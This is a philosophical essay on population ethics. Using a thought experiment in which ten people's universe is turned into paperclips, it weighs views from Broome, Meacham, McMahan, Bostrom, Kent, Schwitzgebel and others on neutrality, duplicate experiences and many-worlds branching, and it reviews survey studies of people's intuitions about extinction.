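In *Modal Ethics*, Roberts (2017) thinks that what people could have done matters to the value of a world. Suppose doctors can save a child's life only by sacrificing a leg. In some possible world, magic saves both the child and the leg, but nobody could have brought that world about. Roberts thinks the possibility of such a world doesn't make the actual outcome any worse. If we apply this to a conversion that nobody could have prevented, the early deaths of the ten don't make the paperclip world worse than the happy world. The loss that counts against the paperclip world is then zero, rather than the 400 it would be if someone could have prevented the conversion.

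This is plausible for outcomes that would require magic, but the ten could have lived to 80 without it. An incurable disease seems just as bad for its victims as one that doctors could have cured but didn't, although there is reason to blame the doctors only in the second case. Roberts ties the ranking of worlds closely to what people ought to do, which helps explain why she gives so much weight to what they can do. Anyone who thinks a pure accident can make the world worse will reject that connection.

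### Broome's argument against neutrality

Other possibilities also matter in John Broome's argument in *Should We Value Population?* (2005). He starts from the intuition in Narveson's slogan, interpreted as a claim about value. Adding a life seems neither good nor bad across a wide range between lives full of suffering and extremely good lives. Broome shares this intuition but argues that it must be wrong.

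His argument compares three options, which we can adapt to the 1,000 later people. The ten live to 80 in all three:

| Future | Later people | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | None | 8,800 |
| Short lives | 1,000 people with 40 good years each | 48,800 |
| Long lives | The same 1,000 people with 80 good years each | 88,800 |

Suppose that both kinds of life fall within the neutral range, and that "neutral" means "equally good":

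1. Short lives are as good as the empty future.
2. Long lives are as good as the empty future.
3. So short lives and long lives are equally good.
4. But long lives are better, because they are better for 1,000 people and worse for nobody.

The last two claims contradict each other. If neutrality means equality, adding people can be neutral at only one level of welfare, as it is on the critical-level view.

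A defender can say instead that the empty future is neither better nor worse than the others, but not exactly as good either. Broome illustrates this with Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight for France. Perhaps neither choice was better, but they weren't equally good. Similarly, the empty future can be neither better nor worse than either of the other two, even though long lives are better than short ones.

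This removes the contradiction, but it makes neutrality "greedy", as Broome puts it. In a smaller version of the example, only ten people could come after the ten now alive:

| Future | Each of the ten | Each of the later ten |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 80 years | Never exists |
| Unequal | 80 years | 40 years |
| Shared | 60 years | 70 years |

The unequal future isn't worse than the empty one, because it only adds people within the neutral range. The shared future is better than the unequal one, since the ten lose 20 years each, the later ten gain 30, and the result is more equal. So the shared future isn't worse than the empty one. But compared with the empty future, it takes 200 years from the ten, and its only other change is to add people, which was supposed to be neutral. A bad change plus a neutral one should be bad overall, but here the neutral change has cancelled out the bad one.

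It can swallow up good changes too, which creates a problem for anyone who thinks that the happy world is better by exactly 400 units. One way to model a neutral range is to apply the critical-level formula at every level *c* in the range, and to call the happy world better only if its value is higher at all of them:

Difference = 400 + 1,000 × (80 − c)

This is 80,400 if *c* is zero and −19,600 if *c* is 100, and it is positive only if *c* is below 80.4. So if the neutral range includes lives of 81 good years, the happy world is neither better nor worse than the paperclip world. If the range has no upper limit, making the later lives longer won't change this. On this model, then, neutrality prevents us from saying that the paperclip world is worse, even though it was supposed to leave the ten people's loss as a reason to say so.

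Broome draws a similar conclusion about global warming. He estimates that it will kill tens of millions of people, but it will also change the size of the population for centuries. If that change is neutral in the greedy sense, it may cancel out the badness of the deaths. Broome finds this absurd and gives up neutrality as a claim about value, though he allows that it might survive as a claim about duty. He also considers reducing the importance of future people by giving less weight to later welfare. But a strong enough discount would make the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars much worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War.

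Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, defends greedy neutrality by treating two options as incommensurate when we may reasonably prefer either. This works well for a choice between a small family and a large one, but it is much less attractive if it means we may reasonably prefer a universe of paperclips to one in which the ten live twice as long and a thousand happy people come after them.

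### Letting the ranking depend on the options

Roberts responds to Broome's contradiction differently, restricting neutrality by making a world's rank depend on which other worlds people could have brought about. If all three of the original futures are available, the 1,000 people with short lives each lose 40 years they could have had. This loss counts because they exist in the world where they suffer it, so the future with short lives is worse than the empty one. But if nobody could have given them more than 40 years, they suffer no avoidable loss, and adding them is neutral.

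Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* uses a similar idea to decide which choices are permissible. Each person who exists in an outcome is harmed by the amount their welfare falls short of the highest they have in any available outcome, counting zero where they don't exist. A choice is permissible only if no other choice does less total harm.

| Future | Harm if all three are available | Harm if long lives are impossible |
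|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Short lives | 40,000 | 0 |
| Long lives | 0 | Not available |

If the only options are the happy world and the paperclip world, converting the universe does 400 units of harm and leaving it happy does none, so we must choose the happy world.

This approach gives up the principle of independence, which says that our preference between two options shouldn't depend on what else is available. Meacham thinks this is an advantage because of Parfit's mere addition paradox, which compares three populations:

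- **Small:** ten people at 10
- **Mixed:** ten people at 10 and ten more at 5
- **Large:** twenty people at 9

Mixed seems at least as good as Small, since it only adds people with good lives. Large seems better than Mixed, and Small seems at least as good as Large. These judgments can't all be right if independence holds and at least one option is always permissible. Meacham keeps all three by applying each judgment only when there are just two options. When all three populations are available, choosing Small does no harm, choosing Mixed does 40 units of harm, and choosing Large does 10, so we should choose Small. Karnofsky's utilitarian joined two pairwise comparisons to argue for extra lives, and giving up independence blocks that argument too.

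Ordinary judgments about right and wrong can also depend on what other options are available. You don't have to run into a burning building to save a child. But if you do go in and could easily carry out two children, it would be wrong to bring out only one. The extra option doesn't change which outcomes are better, though, so saving one child is still better than saving none.

Giving up independence can lead to verdicts that are very hard to accept. Suppose the ten must choose between the conversion and two policies, under each of which they live to 80. One policy leads to 500 later people with 80 good years and 500 with 70. The other leads to 1,000 different people, half with 79 good years and half with 71. Like defenders of wide views, Meacham pairs up different people across the outcomes, in the way that minimizes the harm in each outcome. Under either policy, 500 people then get one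 year less than their counterparts, so each policy does 500 units of harm. The conversion does only 400, so on Meacham's view we must choose it, even though every later person would have had a long and happy life under either policy. If one of the policies were unavailable, the other would do no harm and the conversion would be wrong.

Meacham discusses a smaller case in which his rule requires us to create nobody rather than either of two happy pairs of people. He suggests that this seems wrong only because we mistakenly rely on independence. That might explain our reaction when the alternative is creating nobody, but it is much harder to accept that a second happy future could oblige us to kill the ten.

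Without independence, we also can't tell where a world ranks just from what happens in it. If the conversion is a chance event, nobody chooses between the two worlds, so there are no options for Meacham's rule to compare. This wouldn't worry Meacham, who thinks rankings of worlds are interesting only if they bear on what we ought to do. Roberts does want to rank worlds, and avoids inconsistency by describing them more exactly. The future with short lives then counts as one world if people could have made those lives longer, and as another if they couldn't. But as Meacham notes, if the available options are part of the description, the same outcome can never occur in two different choices, so independence no longer rules anything out.

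### Whether it has to be the same person

When we say that Ruth loses 40 years, we are comparing her life with the longer one she would have had. On David Lewis's counterpart theory, which Meacham adopts, Ruth could have lived to 80 if someone sufficiently like her does in another possible world. The Ruth of the happy world is exactly like her up to the turning point, so this comparison is as secure as any of its kind. It would be less secure if the two histories separated earlier.

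McMahan argues in *It Might Have Been!* that a person may have no reason to regret missing a better life, even one she herself would have lived. He imagines a young philosopher who fails to get a job in a prestigious department and accepts one elsewhere. At first she reasonably regrets the life she has missed. Later she has a child with a colleague. She still thinks the other life would have been better, but she no longer regrets missing it, because it wouldn't have included her child.

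McMahan calls this the Divergent Lives Problem. He thinks our reason to regret missing another possible life depends on how much that life would have contained of what we actually care about, and on how similar we would have been to who we are now. An event can therefore be worse for someone in two senses. It is worse in the life-comparative sense if it makes their life less good overall, and worse in the egoistic-reason sense if they have, or will have, a self-interested reason to prefer that it not happen.

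The conversion is worse for Ruth in both senses. Her two lives are identical until she is 40, and the longer one would have continued the friendships and plans she already had. Just before the conversion, she had strong reason to want it not to happen, even though she didn't know it was coming.

But suppose that the histories separate earlier, when people adopt the energy source that leads to the conversion. By luck, a man called Ben is born either way. With the new energy source, he marries Clara, has two children and dies in the conversion at 40. Without it, he lives to 80 in another country and never meets Clara. In the life-comparative sense, adopting the energy source deprives him of 40 years, but he may not wish to undo that decision, since the longer life would not continue the one he cares about. He still has a strong reason to want the conversion itself not to happen, because he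 could then live to 80 with Clara and the children.

David Velleman argues that it is irrational to regret what might have been. He thinks we should measure harm by comparing how people are with how they were before. McMahan objects that a choice may leave us better off than we were but much worse off than another choice would have. It is hard to believe that regretting such a choice would be irrational.

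McMahan also reconsiders Parfit's example in which we must cancel one of two medical programmes. One treats pregnant women, so that 1,000 children who would have had intermittent pain throughout their lives are born without the condition. The other treats women before they conceive, so that 1,000 children without the condition are born instead of 1,000 different children with it. Parfit thought the programmes equally worthwhile, and took this to support the view that whether a bad effect is worse for anyone makes no moral difference.

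McMahan agrees about the programmes but rejects that general view. Fetuses have hardly any stake in their distant futures, and people who grow up with the pain will probably have loved ones and projects they wouldn't have had without it. Cancelling either programme may therefore be worse for nobody in the egoistic-reason sense. But when a harm would be worse for an existing person in that sense, McMahan thinks we have a stronger reason to prevent it than to ensure that a better-off person is born instead of someone else.

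If he is right, it matters less than it first seems whether the same person would have had the better life. Injuring a fetus is then much like creating a worse-off person instead of a better-off one. Most of us think there is a strong reason not to injure a fetus, so there should also be a fairly strong reason to create the better-off person. It is still puzzling how that reason could disappear when the alternative is to create nobody, and McMahan leaves this question open.

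The answer matters for Lucy and the rest of the 1,000, but the argument doesn't show that they lose anything by never existing. McMahan thinks we may be able to have self-interested regrets only about lives we ourselves could have had. In the paperclip world, Lucy never exists, so she can't regret missing a life.

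## Whether it matters that the happy world exists as well

If both universes are real and only one turns into paperclips, people exactly like the ten still live to 80 in the other universe, and a thousand happy people still come after them. Whether that makes the conversion any less bad depends on how many experiences two identical people have between them, and on whether a second run of the same events has any value.

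### One experience or two

Until the turning point, Ruth and her double have exactly the same thoughts and feelings. In *Quantity of Experience*, Bostrom asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or only one. On the view he calls Duplication, the brains produce two experiences that feel exactly alike, while on Unification they both produce the same single experience. This question is separate from personal identity, since two people might share one experience, or one person might have two at once.

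Suppose the universe that turns into paperclips would otherwise have stayed identical to the other one for good. On Duplication, the conversion removes 80,400 good years. On Unification it removes none, because the same years still occur in the happy universe. But if the two universes would have diverged at the turning point anyway, the missing years would have been different from the ones in the happy universe, and both views count the loss. Here are the good years in both universes together:

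| | Both stay happy | One turns into paperclips | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication, whether or not they would have diverged | 177,600 | 97,200 | 80,400 |
| Unification, if they would have stayed identical | 88,800 | 88,800 | 0 |
| Unification, if they would have diverged | 169,200 | 88,800 | 80,400 |

So under Unification, the conversion is harmless only if it comes from outside and the universes would never have diverged by chance. If the conversion was itself a chance event, other chance events would very probably have separated the universes sooner or later. If they had stayed identical for ten more years, with no births in that time, Unification would reduce the loss by only 100 years.

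Even in the special case, the zero applies only to the amount of experience. If Ruth and her double are two people who share their experiences, Ruth still dies at 40 and, on the deprivation account, loses 40 years. She goes on living only if they are one person with two bodies.

Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is that Unification has far-fetched implications about pain. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no more pain, so there would be no objection to it on that ground. Torturing someone would also add no pain to the world if an exact copy of the victim's resulting brain state existed elsewhere.

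The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks is quite likely. Chance processes would then produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere, whatever we did. On Unification, we could never cause a pain or a pleasure that wouldn't have existed anyway.

He also argues that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a big enough universe, some unlucky observers get a reading of 3.1 degrees by mistake. We can still trust our reading, because accurate readings are much more common than mistaken ones. But if Unification is true, each possible experience occurs only once, so there are presumably as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, and our reading is very weak evidence of the true temperature.

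Arnold Zuboff defends Unification with a case in which surgeons gradually swap the parts of two identical brains lying at opposite ends of a table. If you start as one of the brains, you end up on the other side without ever seeming to jump across, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this may be a puzzle about who you are, but that there can still be two streams of experience throughout.

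None of this proves Duplication. One LessWrong commenter, for example, accepts that two perfectly synchronized torture victims are one victim in two places. The argument about evidence seems harder to dismiss, because someone who accepts Unification has to explain some other way how we can learn anything in a very large universe.

There may also be cases between one experience and two. Bostrom imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind, and imagines splitting each of its wires lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. Once the halves can no longer affect each other, there are two computers and two streams of experience. He also considers a computer with slightly random parts that happens to carry out the right calculation. The more random the parts, the less it counts as running the program, so he suggests that it might produce 0.85 of a mind, for example. The twin universes are completely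 cut off from each other, so on this account they contain two full sets of experiences.

### What a second copy is worth

Someone can accept that there are two experiences and still think the second adds nothing. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) imagines that Alice is dying at 21, but we can scan her brain and run the rest of her life on a computer. We could run the same life a billion times, or run a billion different people's lives once each. None of these simulations would affect the outside world. Kent calls the view that repeating Alice's life adds no value "replication futility", and the view that it adds less than a different life would "replication inferiority".

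Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion identical Alices would be less good to create than a billion different people. Boredom can't be the reason, because no copy of Alice remembers any other. It may also seem unfair to give Alice all the lives and other people none, but letting a twin universe continue takes nothing away from anyone else. The choice is between a copy and paperclips, so replication inferiority alone doesn't make the conversion harmless. If a second copy is worth half as much as the first, the loss is 40,200.

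Kent also argues that tiny differences can't matter much. Suppose everyone in one universe would have seen red as a very slightly different shade, with no other effects. Every experience involving red would then differ between the universes, so a strict follower of Unification has to count those experiences twice. It is hard to believe that such a small difference would turn a harmless conversion into a catastrophe. If exact copies add nothing, near-copies should add very little, so the loss would depend on how different the two futures would have been. A difference of a few atoms wouldn't make it large.

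Discounting duplicate lives also causes problems within a single universe. We would need some measure of how similar two lives are, and Kent asks whether the lives of two worker ants, or two cows, are very different. If there is a limit to how varied lives can be, any large enough human population will also contain near-copies. Someone who discounts a twin universe may therefore have to discount some of the 10³⁰ future lives in Newberry's estimate.

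Parfit thought that dividing into two people would be about as good for you as ordinary survival, even though the two lives together would be twice as long. Kent reads this as leaning towards replication futility. But Parfit was asking what division is worth to the person who divides. Ruth and her double already exist separately, and each has another 40 years of life to lose.

### A hundred copies of a simulation

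In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that we live in a computer simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in step. The organization that runs them has almost no money left and gives us a choice:

- **A:** It keeps one copy and shuts down the other 99.
- **B:** It takes a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 copies and a 99% chance of losing them all.

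If each copy has 80,400 good years ahead of it, A saves 80,400 years for certain, and B has a 1% chance of saving 8,040,000, which also averages 80,400. A utilitarian who counts every copy in full should be indifferent between them. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would. He explains this by an intuition he calls "identical copy immortality", that losing some copies matters little as long as one survives. If only one copy counts, A still saves 80,400 years, but B saves an average of 804.

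Several people replied that we can prefer A without discounting copies. One said that a cautious person would take a certain good over a 1% chance of a good a hundred times as large. Another answered that caution about money makes sense because the first $100 is worth more to us than the last, so we still have to explain why the first copy would be worth more than the hundredth. A third thought the preference was self-interested and that an impartial utilitarian would be indifferent. Someone else preferred B because A guarantees 99 deaths, while B gives everyone a chance.

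Others have tried to work out how much a copy is worth. One proposal is to count only the information that distinguishes it from the others. If there were nine identical Bobs and one Alice, and we had to destroy eight of the ten, this would give us a reason to spare Alice. But applied to ordinary people, the proposal makes eccentrics count for more than everyone else. A modified version stops counting differences beyond a certain point, so that all ordinary people count equally and only very close copies count for less. This gives more acceptable answers, though the cut-off seems chosen to produce them.

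In one commenter's version of the case, which is closer to the two universes, somebody else guarantees to keep another 50 copies running. If one surviving copy is enough, we should no longer mind if the organization turns off all 100 of its own and spends the money on a good time. The commenter still thought that would be worse than either A or B, and concluded that being indifferent between A and B is counterintuitive but not wrong. I find this persuasive. The guaranteed copies may make us less anxious about extinction, but switching off the rest still seems to matter.

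Our preference for A may also have little to do with experience. One surviving copy is enough to preserve every symphony and finish every star map, so someone who cares mainly about achievements has a reason to choose A even if every copy's happiness counts in full. Dai says the intuition applies only to copies that are relatively near each other. If so, it gives us little reassurance about a twin universe completely cut off from ours.

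### A device that destroys one branch

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe. The branches share a past and then separate, much like the universes in the puzzle.

Suppose a device measures a particle, then instantly destroys the Earth if the result is "up" and does nothing if it is "down". On the many-worlds interpretation, both results occur, each in its own branch. Such a device is obviously harmful. But if extra copies don't count, it seems harmless, because everyone who dies in one branch has a copy in the other with exactly the same past. So we seem to have a reason to count copies.

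This conclusion is premature, because the people in the two branches would not have remained copies. Roko points out in *MWI, copies and probability* that copies of a person in different branches may be almost indistinguishable after a day, but after decades they will probably have different jobs and partners. So even on Unification, most of the years the device destroys would have differed from those in the other branch.

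We still need to know how bad the loss is. Branches are not simply extra universes of the same size. Each has a weight, which Roko compares to the thickness of a branch on a tree. When a branch splits, the new branches together are only as thick as the old one. Physicists use the same weights as the probabilities of the results they will see. If *w* is the weight of the branch in which the device goes off, and a full future is worth 80,400:

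Loss = *w* × 80,400

With two equal branches, the loss is 40,200, the same as the expected loss from an ordinary bomb that has an even chance of destroying the only universe. So the device is exactly as bad as the bomb, which seems right.

David Deutsch argued in 1999 that rational people in a branching universe must treat the weights as probabilities. Wallace (2005) examines the principles behind this argument in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he doesn't necessarily still endorse. One of them, Dominance, implies that we should prefer a good result in every branch to the same result in only some, so we should reject the device. A possible exception is "quantum roulette", in which you win money in some branches and die instantly and painlessly in the rest, so that every surviving version of you is rich. Wallace is sceptical even of this, and thinks it could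 appeal at most to someone who cares only about their own feelings.

Mallah (2009) argues in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* that what matters is the total "measure of consciousness", which is smaller when fewer branches contain living people. The survivors in the other branches gain nothing to make up for this loss.

Deutsch's argument also works only if we are indifferent to branching itself. Otherwise we might count branches, giving a thin one as much importance as a thick one. Wallace replies that microscopic events cause branching all the time, so nobody could keep track of it. Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, objects that we might be able to cause more branching on purpose, and that practical difficulties can't settle what the probabilities are. Mallah thinks Wallace's case depends instead on the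 claim that in quantum mechanics there is no such thing as the number of branches. If that is true, we can't count branches the way we count the two universes.

Even so, it is unclear why a person in a thin branch should matter less. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), Huw Price compares this with ordinary chance. If you survive an operation with both legs, you don't worry about the possible version of you who lost them, because he doesn't exist. In the many-worlds picture, he does. Whether he should count for less because his branch is thin then looks like a question of fairness between real people, which a rule for making bets may not answer.

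Weighting branches can also make the calculation unstable. Kent, in *One world versus many* (2009), imagines a bet that has ordinary results in nearly every branch but also creates one branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ and a value of −10³⁰. That branch alone contributes −100,000 to the average. If there are infinitely many branches, with weights of 2⁻ⁿ and values of −3ⁿ, their contributions keep growing in size and the average has no finite value. But ordinary probabilities cause the same problem, so it is not a special reason to ignore other branches.

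Roko uses weights to argue that we should care about copies in general. He imagines throwing a grenade with a quantum detonator at someone who says he doesn't value copies of himself. If the grenade fails to explode, it dispenses $100, and Roko asks whether the man should thank you for the money. One commenter replied that a grenade with an ordinary random detonator, which creates no copies, would make him just as angry, so the anger shows only that he doesn't want to risk death. This reply seems correct. The device is terrible for the same reason as any bomb that might go off, and we can say so without deciding what an exact copy in a distant universe is worth.

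### If every possible world exists

In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis defends modal realism, the view that every possible world exists and is as real as ours. On this view, "actual" works like "here", in that people in each world use it to refer to their own. If he is right, the happy world and the paperclip world both exist, even on the first reading of the puzzle, and nothing we did could add or remove either.

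Adams (1974) had already objected to this way of thinking in *Theories of Actuality*. He asks what is wrong with bringing about evils, "since they will occur in some other possible world anyway". If one of the ten refuses to press the button, someone just like them presses it in another world, which seems to leave no reason to refuse.

Lewis answers that our desires are mostly about ourselves. If Ruth wants to live to 80, it doesn't help her that a woman like her does so in another world. Cresswell (2005) reports in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* that Lewis also thought it futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different, because its contents could not have been different. Lewis extends this to morality, saying of evils in other worlds, "They aren't your evils."

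This suits people who think of morality in terms of loyalty or duty, but it seems not to suit anyone who wants as much happiness as possible, no matter whose. Lewis accepted that, writing in a passage Nolan quotes in *What Would Lewis Do?* that "an ethics of our own world is quite universalistic enough", and that it is probably too universalistic already.

Cresswell has a reply that doesn't depend on self-centred desires. We can rank the worlds open to someone and say that they should do something if a world in which they do it is better than any in which they don't. The total view can still rank the happy world first, because it compares the worlds' separate sums and doesn't need to add them together. For a modal realist, saying that someone like you refuses to press the button in another world only means that you could have refused. That you could have refused is part of what makes you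 responsible for pressing it, so it doesn't excuse you.

Mark Heller, who defends Adams's objection, argues that other worlds would matter morally. He describes two drowning children, one on Earth and one on a distant planet, whose would-be rescuers are physically linked so that exactly one child will survive. The rescuer on Earth knows that if she saves the nearby child, the other will drown, and Heller thinks she may therefore have no clear duty to save the nearby one. Similarly, if Nora could save her universe only by turning its twin into paperclips, the total would be the same whatever she did.

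Cresswell agrees that such a link could change our duties, but says that Heller's planet is a distant part of the actual world, not another possible world. He admits that Lewis may have trouble explaining the difference. But if there is no difference, modal realism fails as an account of possibility even without the moral objection. The twin universe in the second reading is also part of what actually exists, but nothing links its fate to ours. Saving one universe doesn't condemn the other, so it still gains a universe's worth of happiness.

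### Whether repetition adds value

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, compares a cosmos that happens once and then ends with one that happens twice in exactly the same way. He describes four views of the second run. His runs come one after the other, while the two universes exist side by side, but Kent found no good reason to treat these cases differently. Applied to the years after the turning point, with invented figures for the second and fourth views, they give:

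| View | Value of two identical happy futures | Loss if one turns into paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Linear value: the second run is worth as much as the first | 160,800 | 80,400 |
| Diminishing returns: it is worth something, but less | 120,600 | 40,200 |
| Equal value: it adds nothing | 80,400 | 0 |
| Loss of value: repetition makes things worse | 70,400 | −10,000 |

On the last view, the conversion is an improvement because rare things are precious. A billion *Mona Lisas* would each be worth very little, and perhaps it is fitting that there is only one Confucius or one Great Barrier Reef. Schwitzgebel wonders whether valuing rarity is only a habit from the market, where we pay more for scarce things.

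Schwitzgebel's main argument against the last two views uses a goldfish that forgets everything after thirty seconds. It swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, sees the same reeds and greets the same fish, and enjoys it as if for the first time. If we stopped it and explained that it had done this before, it would still want to see what was around the next bend. Stopping the goldfish would harm it, however many laps it had swum. He concludes that repetition adds value, though he allows that the first time may be special.

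The argument is strongest for the ten people in the paperclip universe. Like the goldfish, they are in the middle of something good, and their doubles' happiness elsewhere doesn't replace it. The argument is weaker for the 1,000 later people, because they never come to exist and so have nothing to interrupt. Someone who is neutral about creating happy people could accept everything Schwitzgebel says about the goldfish and put the loss at 400.

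Schwitzgebel also thinks it plausible that the universe is infinite and that near-duplicates of us will appear in it infinitely often. Even after the stars have burned out, particles will keep moving, and given endless time they will occasionally form another galaxy like ours by chance. If each repetition adds value, and the added value doesn't shrink towards zero, such a universe is infinitely good. He hopes that such a universe exists.

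But infinite totals can't register the loss of a single universe. If there are infinitely many happy universes and one turns into paperclips, infinitely many remain:

∞ − 80,400 = ∞

If there is also infinite suffering, the total is ∞ − ∞, which has no definite value. Duplication doesn't solve this problem, because although it allows us to add a pain or pleasure to an infinite universe, the totals stay the same. Schwitzgebel points out that on this reckoning, giving money to charity is no better than using it to burn down a neighbour's house. Even a 0.01% chance that the universe is infinite in this way is enough to make the calculation useless.

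He concludes that we should not judge actions by their total effects over the whole life of the cosmos. He thinks we need a rule that gives distant effects less weight or excludes them, though he doubts any such rule will be entirely elegant. If the rule excludes everything beyond our own universe, it also excludes the happy twin, so pressing the button is just as bad as it would be if the twin didn't exist.

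## What studies of people's judgements show

Philosophers on every side of this debate appeal to what most people would think about particular cases. Parfit predicted how most people would compare peace with his two nuclear wars, and many philosophers treat Narveson's slogan as common sense. Psychologists have begun to test these claims, mainly with online surveys. Such surveys can show whether a view has the intuitive support its defenders rely on, but not whether it is true.

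### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 people in Britain. One group of 257 ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. About 83% ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, and were then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and the smaller catastrophe or the one between the two catastrophes. As Parfit had predicted, only a minority (23%) chose the second, which the researchers call finding extinction uniquely bad.

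Other groups read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to think about the long term, pointing out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe. In the last, humanity goes on to live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness unless everyone dies. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans and gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows how many found extinction uniquely bad:

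| What the catastrophe does | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilises people | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Kills people, with a utopia if anyone survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Even a small concern for later people should be enough to make the second difference greater, although the low figures in the first row seem to favour equivalence views, on which extinction is only as bad as the deaths it involves. Suppose a catastrophe kills eight of the ten people in our example, and the two survivors still have 1,000 descendants. The eight lose 320 units. Killing the last two as well takes another 80 units from them and prevents 80,000 in their descendants' lives. The second difference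 is greater if a year of a later person's life counts for more than 3/1,000 as much as a year for one of the ten. So people who chose the first difference either gave later people almost no weight, doubted that humanity would recover, or weren't thinking about the future.

The reminder that humanity could have a long future roughly doubled the share in both countries, which suggests that many participants hadn't been thinking about it. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans chose the first difference.

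The utopia version clearly favours further-loss views, but not any particular one. Participants read that extinction would mean the loss of "all of human knowledge and culture", so they may have been moved by unfinished projects rather than by missing happiness. Missing happiness is also an unlikely explanation for the zebra result, since few participants were probably thinking about how happy future zebras would be. Schubert and colleagues think people feel less strongly for the animals that die, so the end of the species stands out more. If so, many people care about a species in roughly the way Frick thinks we should care about humanity.

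The percentages also leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including anyone who thought extinction would be best. That leaves out about a third of the Oxford students who read the first version.

### What people picture when they think of extinction

None of these experiments removes violence, grief and fear as completely as the paperclip case does. The sterilisation version comes closest to the case in which the ten live to 80 and have no children. But the ten chose not to have children, whereas the people in the sterilisation version are sterilised against their will. Their grief and broken plans could explain the objections, and some of the 47% may have been reacting to a last generation with nobody to care for it.

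Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither:

| Survey | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 185 people, 2022 | 69% | 25% | 7% |
| China, 143 people, 2023 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| United States, 251 people, 2024 | 66% | 27% | 7% |

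Pro-extinctionists therefore have little support in either country, yet about a quarter of people saw nothing good or bad in an event that most participants imagined as a catastrophe full of suffering. Participants thought a painful extinction was worse than a painless one, but on average they thought even a painless one was bad. This counts against the idea that people object only to the suffering. It doesn't rule out an equivalence view, because a painless extinction can still cut lives short.

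The American participants also rated a list of reasons why extinction would be bad. Those they rated strongest were the loss of all human progress, a failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first fits Knutzen's view better than the total view. The second is ambiguous, because protecting future generations could mean making sure they exist or only making sure nobody harms them if they do.

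*Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, in which 3,619 people in seven countries rated twelve principles from 0 to 6. One was that people living today should make sure humanity and civilisation "do not cease to exist because of our actions". Another was that they should maximise the total well-being of present and future people.

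| Country | Prevent extinction | Maximise total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.91 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.01 | 4.66 |
| Japan | 4.60 | 4.19 |
| China | 5.21 | 4.86 |
| India | 5.13 | 5.17 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5.25 | 5.17 |
| South Africa | 5.27 | 5.07 |

Participants rated preventing extinction higher everywhere except India, where the two ratings were almost equal. This suggests that concern about extinction doesn't depend on accepting the total view. But participants rated nearly everything highly, and they never had to choose between principles. The first principle also concerns extinction that we cause, so someone could endorse it because they object to killing, yet be indifferent to an accident that left no later people. The samples from China, India, the Emirates and South Africa lean towards young people and city dwellers.

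Neither of the 2026 papers repeats the comparison between the two catastrophes, so they don't show whether people in China or India find extinction uniquely bad. A cleaner test would use three groups. The first would read the paperclip case itself, the second would read that the ten had freely chosen to have no children, much as in Vinding's case, and the third would read that humanity had already finished everything it set out to do.

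### Whether another happy life makes the world better

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues tested neutrality more directly in two of the nine experiments with Americans in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). They described to participants a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with 0 as neutral. In the first experiment, 157 people imagined a world of a million neutral people and judged whether adding one more person would make it better or worse. They answered from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average was 5.06 for adding someone at +100 and 3.08 for adding someone at −100.

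In the second experiment, 369 people considered either an empty world or one with 10 billion neutral people:

| | Add a person at +100 | Add a person at −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty world | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| World of 10 billion | 4.74 | 3.14 |

In both experiments, people thought a happy addition improved the world about as much as an unhappy one made it worse. This counts against defending neutrality about value, or the corresponding asymmetry, on the grounds that nearly everyone finds it obvious. According to Caviola and colleagues, the economist Dean Spears found something similar when he asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of his participants thought the child's happiness and misery were both morally relevant, while only 15% thought that just the misery was.

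Defenders of neutrality have several replies. Learning that their child will be happy gives an undecided couple one less worry, which is different from giving them a reason to create the child. A cheerful newcomer might also cheer up a million people who feel nothing much, although that can't explain the result for the empty world. Finally, a person at +100 is as happy as anyone could be. Someone who thinks adding a life is neutral within a certain range can place that life above the range and still be neutral about adding people with 80 ordinarily good years.

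The questions were also about which world is better, not about what anyone should do, so they don't test Frick's claim about our reasons.

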